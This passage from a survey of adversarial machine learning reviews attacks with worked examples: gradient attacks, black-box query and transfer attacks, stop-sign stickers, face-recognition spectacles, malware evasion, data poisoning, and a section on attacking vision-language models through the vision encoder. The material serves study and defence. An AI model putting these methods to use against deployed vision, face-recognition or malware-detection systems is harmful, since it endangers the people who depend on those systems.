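On ImageNet, just repeating the one-step method with a target label raised its success rate from 2% to 99%. A researcher who tested a network only with the single step would have concluded that it was nearly invulnerable.

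Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD comes close to the worst case by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss may exist. Random restarts are a weak test for such points because random sampling is likely to miss rare cases.

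### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, went back to looking for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length. For a linear scorer $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ the exact answer is

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

The score changes fastest in the direction of the weights $w$, so the attacker moves the input along that line until the score is zero, a distance of $|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$.

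In the 1,000-input example, the squares of the weights add up to 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. Each input therefore moves by 1.5 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.015 against the sign of its weight, and the whole change has a length of 1.5 / √10, or about 0.47. The gradient sign method produced the same change. DeepFool's version for the $L_\infty$ measure divides the score by the sum of the absolute weights, which again gives 1.5 / 100 = 0.015.

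The agreement depends on the weights all having the same size. Suppose half of them were 0.19 and half 0.01, ignoring signs. The sum is still 100, so the gradient sign method still moves every input by 0.015, with a length of 0.47. DeepFool's Euclidean version moves the heavily weighted inputs by about 0.0157 and the others by less than 0.001, with a length of about 0.35. Half of the inputs that the sign method changes hardly affect the result. Changing them does no harm if the limit is on the largest change to any input, but it is wasteful if the limit is on length.

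The algorithm treats a neural network as linear around the current image, takes the step that would reach the boundary of this linear approximation, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two categories, it estimates the distance to each rival label's boundary and moves toward the nearest one. Finally, it lengthens the total change by 2%, because the steps tend to stop exactly on the boundary. In the linear example, the lengthened change is 0.0153 per input, which gives a score of −0.03.

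On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's changes had an average length of 0.19% of the image's length, compared with 4.7% for the gradient sign method. DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per image, and the gradient sign method took 0.08. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's changes matched those of the L-BFGS search in size and took about one second to find, instead of more than fifty.

The comparison with the sign method favours DeepFool in two ways. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both attacks by Euclidean length, which the sign method does not minimise. They also used one perturbation size for the sign method on all images, just large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, while DeepFool could stop early on the easy ones. They were still right to warn that an attack that overestimates the smallest change needed to fool a network makes the network look more robust than it is.

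### Changing a few pixels

The saliency-map attack keeps the number of altered inputs small. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, begin with the forward derivative, a table of how much each of the network's outputs would change if each input rose slightly. They illustrate it with a tiny network trained to output 1 only if both of its inputs round to 1. When the first input is 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 moves the output from 0.11 to 0.95, although 0.43 still rounds to 0. The derivative is large only in that narrow region, so an attacker can use it to find where small changes to the input have a large effect.

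To push an image towards a target label $t$, they give each pixel $i$ a saliency value. It is zero if raising the pixel would lower the target's output, or would raise the other outputs taken together. Otherwise it is

$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\;\Big|\sum_{j \ne t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\Big|$$

where $F_j$ is the output for label $j$. The program changes the pixels with the highest value, recomputes the table and repeats until the label changes or it reaches a limit.

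Few single pixels both raise the target class's output and lower the other classes', so the program looks for pairs. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel would raise the target's output by 5 and the others' by 0.1, while a second would lower the target's by 0.5 and the others' by 6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but together they raise the target's output by 4.5 and lower the others' by 5.9.

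On MNIST, the attack made the model classify a digit as a chosen different digit 97.10% of the time, changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. Each image took less than a second. The changed pixels differ so much from their original values that they appear as specks. People can still read the digit, but they can see the change even though its $L_0$ size is small.

Later work showed that an attacker could succeed by changing fewer than 32 pixels. Carlini and Wagner worked in the opposite direction, first allowing every pixel to change, then repeatedly ruling out the one that contributed least. On their MNIST network, with random target labels, this attack changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 and 56 for two versions of the saliency-map attack. The saliency-map attack's search over pairs of pixels was also impractical for ImageNet pictures, because each step would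 have to consider about 2³⁶ combinations.

Carlini and Wagner's results also cast doubt on whether an earlier experiment showed that the network had learned the shapes people use for digits. Papernot and colleagues had started from a blank image and found that some of the patterns the network accepted as digits (0, 2, 3 and 5) looked like those digits. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their stronger attack, none of the patterns was recognisable.

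### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner took up the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues again and tested which of its details mattered. They wrote the problem for the Euclidean measure as

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta)$$

where $f$ is zero or less only when the network gives the target label $t$. They tried seven choices of $f$ and settled on

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

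Here $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for label $i$, before the final step converts scores into probabilities. The difference is the highest score among the other labels minus the target label's score. Once the target's score is ahead by $\kappa$, increasing its lead has no further benefit.

Using raw scores avoids a problem with the ordinary loss. When a network gives one class a probability close to 1, small changes to the image hardly affect the probabilities, so the gradient is almost zero, but it rises sharply near the decision boundary. For one choice of $f$ built on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is then far too large to finish it well. Raw scores change almost linearly between the two images, so one value of $c$ works throughout.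 On MNIST, the changes had an average length of 4.35 with the usual training loss and 3.47 with the chosen $f$. Two of the other choices failed more than half the time.

The 1,000-input example, where $f$ is the score and $\kappa$ is zero, shows what $c$ does. If every input moves by $d$, the program minimises 1000$d^2$ + $c$(1.5 − 100$d$), and the best $d$ is $c$/20. With $c$ at 0.2, each input moves by 0.01, the score is still 0.5, and the attack fails. With $c$ at 0.3, each input moves by 0.015 and the score reaches zero. Carlini and Wagner find the smallest $c$ that works by repeatedly halving the search range, which here gives the same 0.015 as the other methods. An attacker who wanted a safer margin could set $\kappa$ to 0.5, which moves each input by 0.02 and takes the score to −0.5.

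They also needed to keep each pixel between 0 and 1. They expressed each pixel as ½(tanh $w$ + 1), which lies in that range for any number $w$, and searched over $w$ instead of clipping values outside the range. At the end they rounded each pixel to a whole brightness step, which most earlier researchers had not done, so that the result could be stored as an image file.

Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to test a defence called defensive distillation, which it defeated. The attack found an adversarial example for every image. When the target was the easiest wrong label, it needed changes with an average Euclidean length of 0.17 on CIFAR-10, against 0.85 for DeepFool. On MNIST the averages were 1.36 and 2.11. The attack ran 10 to 100 times more slowly than most earlier Euclidean attacks, but still finished within minutes.

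Some of their claims go slightly beyond their figures. They state that their attacks find closer examples than earlier ones by every measure and on every dataset, but on CIFAR-10 with the easiest label, their largest change was 0.0092, compared with 0.0078 for the iterated sign method. They also write that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, a single brightness step, can give an ImageNet picture any label, but their reported average for the hardest labels is 0.01, or two and a half steps. Neither point affects the main result, since a change of two and a half steps is also invisible.

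### One change for many images

All these attacks compute a new change for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one change $v$ that works on most images at once. They set two conditions, a limit $\xi$ on its size and a minimum share $1-\delta$ of images whose label it must alter:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{P}_x\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

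Here $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label the network gives to $x$. The algorithm starts with $v$ at zero and goes through a set of images. Whenever adding $v$ to an image doesn't change its label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition to $v$ that would, adds it, and shrinks $v$ back to the size limit if necessary. It goes through the set repeatedly until $v$ changes enough labels.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" reports tests of a single perturbation, $v$, computed from 10,000 ImageNet training pictures and added to 50,000 others. It changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on which of six networks was attacked, while changing no pixel by more than 10 brightness steps. When computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one for each category, it still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. These rates include pictures that the network had already labelled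 wrongly, so they probably overstate the damage to accuracy somewhat.

The result, which surprised Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, is unavoidable for a linear scorer because the gradient of its score is the same list of weights for every input. In the 1,000-input example, the change that lowers one score by 2.0 lowers all of them by 2.0, turning every "yes" with a score below 2 into a "no". Inputs that already get a "no" still get one. In the deep networks, the universal change similarly pushed most pictures towards a few dominant labels. Part of the dispute about why adversarial examples exist is whether this means that deep networks are nearly linear or that their boundaries line up for some other reason.

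The attacker needs the gradients only to prepare $v$. Afterwards, someone with no copy of the model can add it to any picture. Some further training on altered pictures lowered the attack's success rate on one network from 93.7% to 76.2%, which is still high. The second figure is for a new change computed for the retrained network.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues take the worst-case loss that measures robustness and train the network to minimise it:

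$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the highest loss the attack budget permits, and in the outer minimisation, the trainer looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep that loss low. If the trainer could make it low for every input, no attack within the budget could succeed.

For a linear scorer, the inner problem has the exact solution described earlier. The attacker lowers the score of a correct "yes" by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. In the 1,000-input example, a budget of 0.02 lowers the score from 1.5 to −0.5. Suppose another scorer uses only 100 of those inputs, with weights of the same size, and gives the same example a score of 1.2. The first scorer has the lower loss in ordinary training because its score is higher. Under attack, the second scorer's score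 falls by only 0.2, to 1.0, so it has the lower loss in adversarial training.

Deep networks have no such formula, so the trainer has to run an attack at every training step. Goodfellow and colleagues had already done this with the one-step method, using a loss that gave equal weight to ordinary and altered digits. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the altered digits. But Goodfellow and colleagues tested the network with the same one-step method they had used to train it. Mądry and colleagues later found that, for large budgets, networks trained this way learn to handle only the narrow range of examples that one step produces and have no resistance to PGD.

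Mądry and colleagues' procedure runs PGD on each batch of training images, treats the altered images as fixed, and takes an ordinary training step on them. A theorem by Danskin justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. They acknowledge that neither condition holds for real networks, and rely instead on their observation that the loss under attack fell steadily during training. With seven attack steps, each training step takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

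Training against PGD also needs a larger network. Small networks trained this way assigned every image to the same category, even though ordinary training of the same networks worked well. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the decision boundary, which has to go around a small box of permitted changes at each image as well as separating the images.

They trained and tested with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 8 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255. The percentages are shares of test images that the trained networks classified correctly.

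| Attack, with full access | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8 of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, strongest run | 89.3% (100 steps, best of 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |

For comparison, an ordinary MNIST network scored 99.2% without an attack and 6.4% against the one-step method, so the improvement is very large. Mądry and colleagues call the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory", which seems right for a network that fails on more than half the images under attack. That network was also less accurate on unaltered images than the same kind of network with ordinary training, which reached 95.2%.

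These 2017 results are upper limits on robust accuracy. On MNIST, measured accuracy fell each time Mądry and colleagues strengthened PGD with more steps or more starting points. Their formula provides the security guarantee they describe only if the trainer solves the inner maximisation problem exactly, and PGD solves it approximately.

The MNIST figure is also easier to achieve than it seems from the budget of 0.3, which is almost ten times the one for CIFAR-10. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a network that rounded every pixel to black or white would undo nearly any change smaller than 0.5. This would not work on photographs, so success on MNIST is weak evidence of success on them. Accuracy on MNIST also dropped sharply once the budget went a little beyond the 0.3 used in training.

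### Access and the size of the change

A successful white-box attack proves that the model fails on at least one input within the perturbation budget, even if that input is unlikely to occur and no real attacker could have found it.

The saliency-map attack needs the complete network, including its weights, but not the training data. Carlini and Wagner call the assumption of full access "conservative and realistic" because an attacker without it can train a substitute model and attack that. Whether the assumption is realistic depends on how well attacks transfer from the substitute to the original model, which white-box experiments cannot establish.

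The budget is a separate assumption, for which Mądry and colleagues chose the $L_\infty$ limit as a recently studied stand-in for visual similarity while calling for broader notions of similarity. A network that resists every change of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel may still fail when someone tilts the picture slightly, because tilting changes the brightness of many pixels by far more than 8 steps but leaves the object just as recognisable.

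### Gradient attacks on vision-language models

Researchers now use the same methods on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary text. In these models, a network called a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the question. The combined model is differentiable with respect to the pixels, so an attacker can compute a gradient for the picture, as with a classifier.

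*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) applied PGD to the pictures given to two models, LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, left the questions unchanged, and measured how far the accuracy of the answers fell. The developers of both models have published the weights, so anyone who downloads either model has full access to it.

Computing gradients through a large language model takes a lot of memory. The attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) avoids this by using only the vision encoder. If the encoder misrepresents a picture, the language model that receives its output is likely to be misled too. In the experiments, this approach substantially reduced memory use and running time and was still effective on several models. An attacker may therefore need full access to only one component, and far less computing power than the size of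 the whole model suggests.

The tests and the defence have changed less than the models. *TTP* (2025), which proposes a different defence for vision-language models, describes PGD as the standard way to measure robustness in practice. It says adversarial training and its variants are still the most effective defences but need a lot of data and computation. Tests often allow smaller changes to the image than in 2017. The main test in *PDA* (2026), for instance, allows changes of 2 brightness steps out of 255, a quarter of what Mądry and colleagues allowed on CIFAR-10, though the paper also tests larger changes.

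The weights of most commercial models are secret, so an attacker cannot compute their gradients. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports attacks on such models using images prepared on substitute models. These attacks again depend on transferability.

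## Experiments with limited access and in the physical world

Without a model's parameters, an attacker's options depend on what the system returns. An attacker who can't query the system at all can only make an adversarial example on another model and hope that it transfers. If the system returns labels or scores, the attacker can use them to build a substitute model that more closely matches it, or to attack the system directly.

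### Attacking a substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a digit classifier on MetaMind, an online service that trained models automatically on its customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and got access to a classifier that was 94.97% accurate, but MetaMind did not reveal the classifier's architecture or parameters. The attack used only the labels that the classifier gave to new images, and none of the uploaded digits.

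The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had MetaMind label them, and trained a substitute network on the labelled images. For each image, they then worked out which pixel changes most affected the substitute's score for that label, shifted the pixels by 0.1 accordingly, and had MetaMind label the new image. Each round doubled the collection, so six rounds turned 100 images into 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400. Querying with random noise had not worked, probably because noise doesn't resemble digits.

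The finished substitute labelled only 67% of test digits correctly, but when the researchers used it to alter 10,000 digits with the fast gradient sign method, MetaMind's classifier got 78.72% of them wrong. With a substitute that started from 150 real MNIST digits, the figure was 84.24%. Both results are for a large budget, 0.3. On the researchers' own traffic-sign classifier, between 64% and 69% of the altered images transferred, and the least accurate of three substitutes did about as well as the others. A substitute therefore doesn't need to be good at the task, as long as its decision boundaries are roughly where the target's are.

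Papernot and colleagues concluded that the substitute's architecture matters little, but their figures support this only weakly. With a perturbation budget of 0.4, the share of examples that transferred ranged from 43% to 76% across nine architectures, and was highest when the substitute had the same architecture as the target. The budget mattered even more. In one series of tests, raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the share that transferred from 22% to 85%.

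Other researchers had less success with the method. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, compared it with their own attack and found that it fooled an MNIST network on 40.6% of images and a CIFAR-10 network on 76.1%. The rates fell to 7.48% and 11.48% when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label. Similarly, the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports that Liu and colleagues, who studied large image models, found untargeted examples that transfer easily, but that targeted examples rarely kept their intended label.

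Adversarial examples also transfer between quite different kinds of model. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, made adversarial digits for five kinds of model and tested each set on all five. A decision tree, which classifies by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the pixels, misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the digits, depending on the model they were made for. A neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. A majority vote of all five models still failed on up to 44.14%, so combining different models gives only partial protection. The changes made to fool the decision tree were about a tenth the size of the others, which may explain some of the low rates.

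The same paper reduced the number of queries by extending only a random selection of the images in later rounds. Starting with 100 images, three doubling rounds followed by three rounds of 100 new images each would take 1,100 queries, instead of 6,400 if all six rounds doubled the set. After 800 queries to each model, 96.19% of the researchers' adversarial examples fooled a model they had trained on Amazon's service, and 88.94% fooled one they had trained on Google's. The 2026 attacks on commercial vision-language models mentioned earlier also rely on substitute models.

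### Estimating gradients from scores

Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid the losses that occur in transfer. Their attack, ZOO (short for "zeroth order optimization"), needs the target's score for every category. It raises one pixel value slightly and asks for the scores, then lowers the same value and asks again. The difference gives the slope for that value:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x+h\,e_i) - f(x-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

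Here $e_i$ is a change to value $i$ alone, and $h$ is 0.0001. The function $f$ is Carlini and Wagner's, adapted to use the probabilities the target returns instead of its internal scores.

In the 1,000-input example, raising an input with a weight of 0.1 by 0.0001 gives a score of 1.50001, and lowering it by the same amount gives 1.49999. Dividing the difference in scores, 0.00002, by the difference in input values, 0.0002, gives the weight, 0.1. An attacker can find every weight this way with 2,000 queries, and can reuse the weights on any input because a linear scorer's gradient never changes.

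A deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so the attacker has to estimate it again at every step. A 32 by 32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. At two queries per value, one step takes 6,144 queries and a hundred steps take 614,400. For one ImageNet network, whose inputs are 299 by 299 colour photographs, a single step would take 536,406 queries.

ZOO therefore updates only 128 values at a time. For large photographs, it also searches for a coarse 32 by 32 pattern, which it then enlarges to cover the picture. For difficult images, it gradually makes the pattern finer and concentrates on the regions where the changes have been largest.

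On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the untargeted attack made the networks misclassify every image, with changes nearly as small as those of the white-box attack. On 150 ImageNet photographs, it succeeded 88.9% of the time within 1,500 updates, or 384,000 gradient queries per image, but the changes were about three times as large as the white-box ones. In the hardest test, Chen and colleagues made the network label a bagel "grand piano", which took 20,000 updates, more than five million queries and over four hours.

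The researchers ran these tests on their own computers, where queries were free. A commercial service might charge for five million queries or detect them. A change of 0.0001 is only about a fortieth of one brightness step, so a service that accepts only ordinary image files would round it away. The attacker would then have to use a larger $h$ and accept a rougher estimate.

### Attacking with labels alone

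Many systems return only the top label. Most small changes to an image don't change that label, so an attacker can't tell which ones bring the model closer to an error. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the boundary attack, which starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and gradually makes it more like the original while keeping it misclassified.

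At each step the program tries a small random sideways move that keeps the image at the same distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, it tries a small move towards the original. It keeps only moves that leave the label wrong, so the image travels along the decision boundary and gets closer to the original. The program adjusts the size of the sideways moves so that about half of them succeed. For a targeted attack, it starts from a photograph of the target category.

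The boundary attack starts with an adversarial example, so it is judged by how small the change becomes. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini and Wagner's attack, both of which had full access to the network. The boundary attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image to reach this result. An attacker who only wants a change that people overlook can stop much sooner. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, people could clearly see a cat and no trace of the original Dalmatian, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

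Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from the company Clarifai, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities. They show five successful attacks on each but give no success rate. These models were harder to fool. Most of the squared changes were between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so a typical pixel changed by 100 to 300 times as much as in the ResNet-50 test, and some of the noise was slightly noticeable.

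Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of queries. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of Face Forgery Detection with Decision-based Black-box Attacks* (2023) describes one successor, RayS, which searches a discrete set of directions and needs no gradient estimate. *ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two directions at the same distance. If only one of them fools the model, that direction is better. Measuring the distance to the boundary by repeated halving would take about ten queries per direction for an accuracy of one part in a thousand. In tests on six image classifiers, ADBA had higher success rates within a limited number of queries.

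### Printed photographs

In all the experiments described so far, the attacker sends the model a digital file. When the model's input comes from a camera, blur, noise and lighting also change the image, and the attacker doesn't control them. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether adversarial examples survive these changes. They altered ImageNet photographs using full access to the network, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and gave the cropped photos to the same network. They held the phone roughly straight above the page in normal indoor light and didn't adapt the attack to the camera.

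The table shows the share of images that the network classified correctly. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images, and the attack could change each pixel by at most 16 brightness steps out of 255.

| Attack | Altered file | Photo of altered print | Photo of unaltered print |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

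The attack that fooled the network most often with digital files fooled it least often once the pictures were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps make subtler changes, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy. The network misclassified almost two thirds of the photos of pictures altered by the one-step attack, but it also misclassified a fifth of the photos of unaltered pictures, so the attack accounts for about 43 percentage points of the error. An attacker who could choose the pictures would do better. When the researchers used only pictures whose altered files had fooled the network with high confidence, the network classified 5.1% of the one-step photos correctly.

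*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) used the same design with a newer phone and got a different result. Printing destroyed the changes made by ordinary one-step and PGD attacks, and the network classified the photos correctly. Attacks that computed the loss from the photographed version of the picture worked much better, often reducing accuracy to zero, although they did poorly on the digital files. Unadapted attacks seem to work on photos only with some combinations of printer, camera and network, while adapted ones seem more dependable.

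### Spectacle frames

*Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes an experiment in which Sharif and colleagues printed a coloured pattern on glossy paper with an ordinary inkjet printer and stuck it to the front of a pair of spectacles. The frames covered about 6.5% (roughly 3,300 pixels) of a 224 by 224 face image. The aim was for the wearer either to avoid recognition or to pass as a particular other person.

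To find the pattern, the researchers started with a single colour, drew the frames onto pictures of the wearer, and adjusted the colours by gradient descent. They minimised the total loss over a set of pictures so that the pattern would still work when the wearer moved a little. They also favoured smooth patterns, because neighbouring points in natural images usually have similar colours.

The spectacles fooled face recognition, but under easy conditions. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues point out in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) that pose, lighting and distance from the camera varied little.

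Wearable attacks have since become more varied. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide a face from recognition systems, describes spectacles designed by a generative model to look ordinary, and cloth face masks printed with a universal perturbation. It explains that researchers have tried larger patches and stickers because the area of a spectacle frame is small.

### The dispute over distance and angle

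Lu and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that attacks on road signs would fail because a moving car sees the sign from a different distance and angle in every frame. As Akhtar and Mian summarise the argument, adversarial examples were therefore no concern for object detection in autonomous vehicles.

Researchers responded by including changes in viewing conditions, such as distance, when calculating the attack. Suppose a sign scores 1.5 for "stop" both from nearby and from far away, and the attacker wants both scores below zero. One pattern lowers the nearby score by 3 but raises the distant one by 1. A second pattern lowers both by 1.6. An attacker who considers only the nearby view picks the first pattern, which fails from far away. Averaging over both views leads the attacker to pick the second, which brings both scores to −0.1.

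*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), by Athalye and colleagues, describes a method called Expectation Over Transformation, which generates many views of an object, varying the angle and other conditions, and looks for one pattern that fools a classifier across them. The group then 3D-printed objects with these patterns on their surfaces. The best known is a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most viewpoints.

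Eykholt and colleagues used the same idea on full-sized road signs but included real photographs of signs from different positions, because artificial variations might miss some physical effects. They searched for a change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda\|M\cdot\delta\|_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\,J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

The mask $M$ confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the program limits the size of the change. NPS, a term from Sharif and colleagues, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term is the average loss for the target label $y^*$ over many views $x_i$, and $T_i$ turns and scales the stickers along with the sign.

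Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. Their classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 photographs. They then filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 mph and tested every tenth frame. The classifier made the same error in 84.8% of those frames. Similar stickers, designed to make a second classifier label the sign a speed limit of 80, succeeded in 12 of 15 photographs and 87.5% of the frames. A graffiti-like design succeeded against the first classifier in only 10 of 15 photographs.

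These results answer the objection about distance and angle for those two classifiers, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had trained both classifiers, used full access to them, and cropped each picture to the sign by hand. With partly random crops, the success rate for the chosen label fell to 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second, though they still misclassified the sign 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

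The next dispute centred on cropping, because a real car uses a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene before labelling it. Lu and colleagues tested the published signs on detectors and stated the result in the title of their next paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues left detectors out of their study but reported that an improved version of their method had fooled YOLO, a widely used detector. In December 2017 Lu's group published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, claiming that its examples were the first to do so. Others had already fooled detectors with digital images, so the claim is doubtful unless it covers only physical objects.

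Lu and colleagues were right that an attack that works on a cropped picture may not work on a detector, and their tests showed how much the published demonstrations had left out. Their broader claim that there was no need to worry no longer held by the end of the year. But fooling a detector does not necessarily make a car crash, since the car may compare many frames before it acts.

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposes putting a sticker with small dots on the camera instead of altering the sign. The attacker doesn't have to change each object, and someone looking at the sign sees nothing odd. However, the attacker needs access to the camera, which is harder to reach than a sign in the street.

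### Text, audio and malware

An attacker can use a gradient to make a pixel slightly brighter, but can't change a word slightly. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, and an attacker can compute a gradient for those, but the altered numbers usually don't match any word. The attacker has to choose a real replacement and keep the sentence readable. The reading-comprehension experiment described earlier avoided this problem by adding a sentence and leaving the original words in place.

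Sound varies continuously, as brightness does, so the gradient methods carry over more easily. But if the attacker has to play the recording aloud, it passes through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, which can destroy small changes much as printing does. Kurakin and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by a group that included Carlini and Wagner. The group made recordings that mobile phones recognised as voice commands but people heard as unintelligible speech. Listeners could hear that something was playing, so the change was not imperceptible. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a song with commands hidden in it would be a closer counterpart to an adversarial image.

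Altered malware must still run and do its harm, so the attacker often can't remove the parts that look suspicious, but can add harmless material. Suppose each input of the 1,000-input scorer is 1 if a file has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't, and "yes" means malicious. Adding sixteen harmless features, each with a weight of −0.1, lowers the score from 1.5 to −0.1, and the file passes as benign with all its original features intact.

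The experiments on malicious PDF files described earlier show how much the outcome depends on the attack. Malware detectors also lack a protection that image classifiers have against attacks built on a substitute model. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* notes that targeted examples rarely transfer with their intended label, but that when there are only two categories, any wrong label for a malicious file is the one the attacker wants.

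## Experiments on training data and on what a model reveals

In the experiments described so far, the attacker changed the inputs to a trained model. Other researchers studied attackers who tamper with the training data, or who query a model to learn about its parameters or the records it was trained on. Most of the general reviews described earlier devoted less space to this work than to evasion. Specialised reviews soon followed, including *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), which covers model stealing, and *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

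### Poisoning as a nested problem

Poisoning is harder to plan than evasion because the model doesn't exist yet when the attacker acts. The attacker picks some data, the learner trains on them together with everything else, and the result determines how well the attack did:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{\text{val}},\,\theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, L(D_{\text{train}} \cup D_p,\,\theta)$$

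Here $D_p$ is the poisoned data, $\theta^*$ is the set of parameters that training produces, and $D_{\text{val}}$ is a sample on which the attacker wants the model to do badly. For each new choice of $D_p$, the attacker has to solve the training problem again.

Suppose a spam filter gives each message a suspicion score and sets its threshold halfway between the average scores of legitimate mail and spam. It learns from four legitimate messages that average 2 and four spam messages that average 6, so the threshold is 4. A spammer who wants to get a message scoring 4.5 through adds one training message that scores 12 and is labelled "legitimate". The legitimate average rises to (4 × 2 + 12) / 5 = 4, the threshold rises to 5, and the spam gets through.

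With 400 messages of each kind instead of four, one poisoned message would raise the threshold only to about 4.01, and the spammer would need a hundred to raise it to 5. The effect on this filter depends on the share of poisoned data, and many researchers assumed the same about larger models.

### One image among a hundred

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, approximately solved the nested problem for a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two categories with as wide a gap as possible. Moving one training point slightly usually shifts its boundary smoothly, so they could calculate how the retrained classifier's loss would change as the poisoned point moved. They then moved the point in the direction that raised the loss, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process.

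They tested the attack on pairs of MNIST digits, with 100 training images for each pair. To attack a classifier that distinguished 7s from 1s, for example, they labelled a 7 as "1" and gradually altered its pixels. In the runs they show, one such image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The wrong label alone caused part of the increase, but the altered pixels made it much larger.

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* cites this result as showing that support vector machines are highly vulnerable. That claim is rather strong for a few example runs with so little training data. When Biggio and colleagues averaged over many random training sets, the error rose steadily with the share of poisoned images but varied widely between runs. They also assumed that the attacker knows the training data. They call this assumption generally unrealistic, but suggest that a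 real attacker could use similar data instead.

Deep networks take too long to train for an attacker to solve the nested problem exactly. According to *MetaPoison* (2020), this difficulty had led some researchers to conclude that neural networks resist poisoning better than other learners. Later attacks used approximations instead.

### Poison with correct labels

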